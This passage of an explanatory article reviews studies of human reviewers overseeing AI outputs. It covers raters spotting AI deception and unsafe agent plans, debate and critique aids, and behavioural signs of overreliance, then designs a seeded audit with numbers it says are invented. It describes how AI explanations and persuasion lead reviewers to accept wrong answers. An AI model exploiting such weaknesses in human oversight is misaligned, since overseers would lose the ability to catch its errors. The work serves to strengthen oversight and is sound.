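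*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods on a much larger scale, with 416 raters and 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. Three raters voted on each item. Some raters saw three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. Others worked through subtasks, some of which the AI had already filled in.

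| | Three candidate answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong, unaided | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change when the AI was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Change overall | −0.8 points | +2.0 points |

Overall accuracy does not show the large loss of useful corrections. Raters also recognised 81% of unsafe plans with candidate answers and 85% with subtasks, down from 90% unaided. Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups could explain part of the change.

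The subtasks may have failed because people had so little left to do. On one set of questions, the AI had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers again. The candidate answers also did little to protect raters from the AI's mistakes. On a test of deception, when the AI's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of the raters who chose a candidate picked the right one.

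### Debate and critiques

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Jain and colleagues showed some raters one full output for each side. This avoided the overreliance that a single output caused, but these raters were right 65% of the time, no better than raters with no help. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it.

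*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more promising result with claims about unfamiliar science and technology. People chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI instead argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

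This result is weaker support for debate than it looks. The people who read debates started below chance, so they would have improved to 50% even if the debate had only confused them into guessing. The percentages imply a group of about 90 people, so the 95% interval for their final accuracy is roughly 47% to 68%, which includes 50%. The difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

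Carro and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments, in which debate helped when the debaters could read a source that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters had no such advantage, judges who used debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly.

Each debate could be up to 600 words long, which takes two and a half minutes to read. Reading 200 debates of that length would take more than eight hours, so debate is impractical for a long queue unless a team reserves it for a few important items. Combining reviewers' votes after the debate raised accuracy from 43% to 63%, but this requires several reviewers per item.

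Critiques, in which an AI points out possible flaws, are usually shorter. According to Jain and colleagues, OpenAI's CriticGPT was better than individual people at finding flaws, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. Reviewers who read the same critique might also make more similar mistakes. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four people, the closer agreement could easily be a coincidence.

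*ExCritique* (2026) gives people visual aids for finding problems in large sets of AI explanations. Under a short time limit, people found more faulty explanations with it than with a simpler tool. The experiment did not compare different time limits.

### Signs that someone has stopped checking

A review team could also try to notice overreliance as it happens. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot with planted errors. The participants ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task.

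While planning a trip, people who kept more of the chatbot's errors tended to copy whole paragraphs, five or six times a minute, and leave them unedited. People who kept fewer errors copied less, often edited what they had pasted, and were more likely to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot. A less obvious sign of overreliance was a long pause followed by a question to the chatbot, seen in nine people in a group with high overreliance. One of them reported disagreeing with the chatbot until "it convinced me".

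These are correlations, and Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictor. They also acknowledge that the time limit may have caused some of the behaviour. This is a serious problem for a review team, because a sign that appears whenever people are busy would reflect their workload more than their judgement.

Even a fairly good sign of over-reliance would flag many careful reviewers. Suppose 8 of 40 reviewers rely too much on the AI, and the sign appears in 6 of those 8 and in 8 of the other 32. It would flag 14 reviewers, 8 of whom are careful. Reviewers could also learn to avoid showing such signs, for example by opening every document without reading it.

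A safer use would be to look for conditions where the signs become common, such as the last hour of a shift, and then measure the false acceptance rate there. In a review tool with only "accept" and "reject" buttons, accepting an answer without opening its source might be the equivalent of skipping the task text.

### A seeded audit

A team can measure how load and explanations affect its own work by planting answers it knows are wrong. Suppose 40 reviewers each take part for 12 working days. They get 100 items on each of eight normal days and 200 items, in the same number of hours, on each of four busy days. They see the AI's explanations on half of the normal days and half of the busy days, and a computer randomizes the order of the days.

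Five of every 100 items are planted errors, so errors are equally common on normal and busy days. Each reviewer sees 20 planted errors in each of the four conditions. That makes 800 per condition in total, slightly more than the 770 needed to detect a 10-point interaction. Experts also confirm 800 right answers per condition. The results below are invented.

| Day | Explanations | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d′ | c |
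|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Hidden | 240 of 800 (30%) | 720 of 800 (90%) | 1.8 | −0.38 |
| Normal | Shown | 304 of 800 (38%) | 744 of 800 (93%) | 1.8 | −0.59 |
| Busy | Hidden | 296 of 800 (37%) | 696 of 800 (87%) | 1.5 | −0.40 |
| Busy | Shown | 432 of 800 (54%) | 736 of 800 (92%) | 1.3 | −0.75 |

On normal days, explanations raise false acceptance by 38 − 30 = 8 points. Without explanations, a busy day raises it by 37 − 30 = 7 points. If these effects only added up, reviewers with both would accept 30 + 8 + 7 = 45% of the wrong answers. They accept 54%, so the interaction is

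(54 − 37) − (38 − 30) = 9 points

If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 2 to 16 points. The real uncertainty depends on how much reviewers differ, so the analysis should compare each reviewer with themselves.

How often reviewers accept right answers shows what kind of problem the team has. In this example, explanations mostly make reviewers more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, so hiding the explanations would help. Busy days make reviewers worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the team needs a lighter load or easier checking.

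The team should decide beforehand what counts as catching an error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos and disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with planted errors and 17% of cases without them. Some may have kept their own rating because it was already right. In an accept-or-reject queue, the measure should be the final decision, because an error that a reviewer doubts but accepts still gets through.

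Reviewers may recognise planted items, for example from odd formatting or a repeated topic. If they recognise and reject a fifth of the planted items, every false acceptance rate in the table falls by a fifth, and the interaction falls from 9 points to about 7. Recognition can also make workload appear to affect acceptance when it doesn't. Suppose reviewers would accept 40% of wrong answers however busy they were, but spot 20% of the planted ones on normal days and only 5% on busy days. The measured rates would then be 32% and 38%, and the team would wrongly conclude from the 6-point difference that reviewers accept more wrong answers when they are busy.

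Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Liu and colleagues concede that theirs don't fully reproduce a chatbot's natural mistakes. The best source of errors to plant is the team's own records of errors that reached customers, along with the AI's original explanations, since explanations written for the audit might be more or less persuasive. Those records include only errors that somebody eventually found, so the audit will probably still underestimate how many of the hardest errors get through.

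If 5% of the AI's answers are already wrong, planting five errors per 100 items roughly doubles the error rate, and reviewers who notice may become more suspicious of everything. The team could plant only one error per 100 items, but would need five times as many working days for the same precision. It could also try both rates with separate groups of reviewers to see whether the rate affects how they review. Telling reviewers immediately about each planted error they miss might improve their work, but it would also show them how often the team plants errors, so the team should save that feedback until the audit is over.
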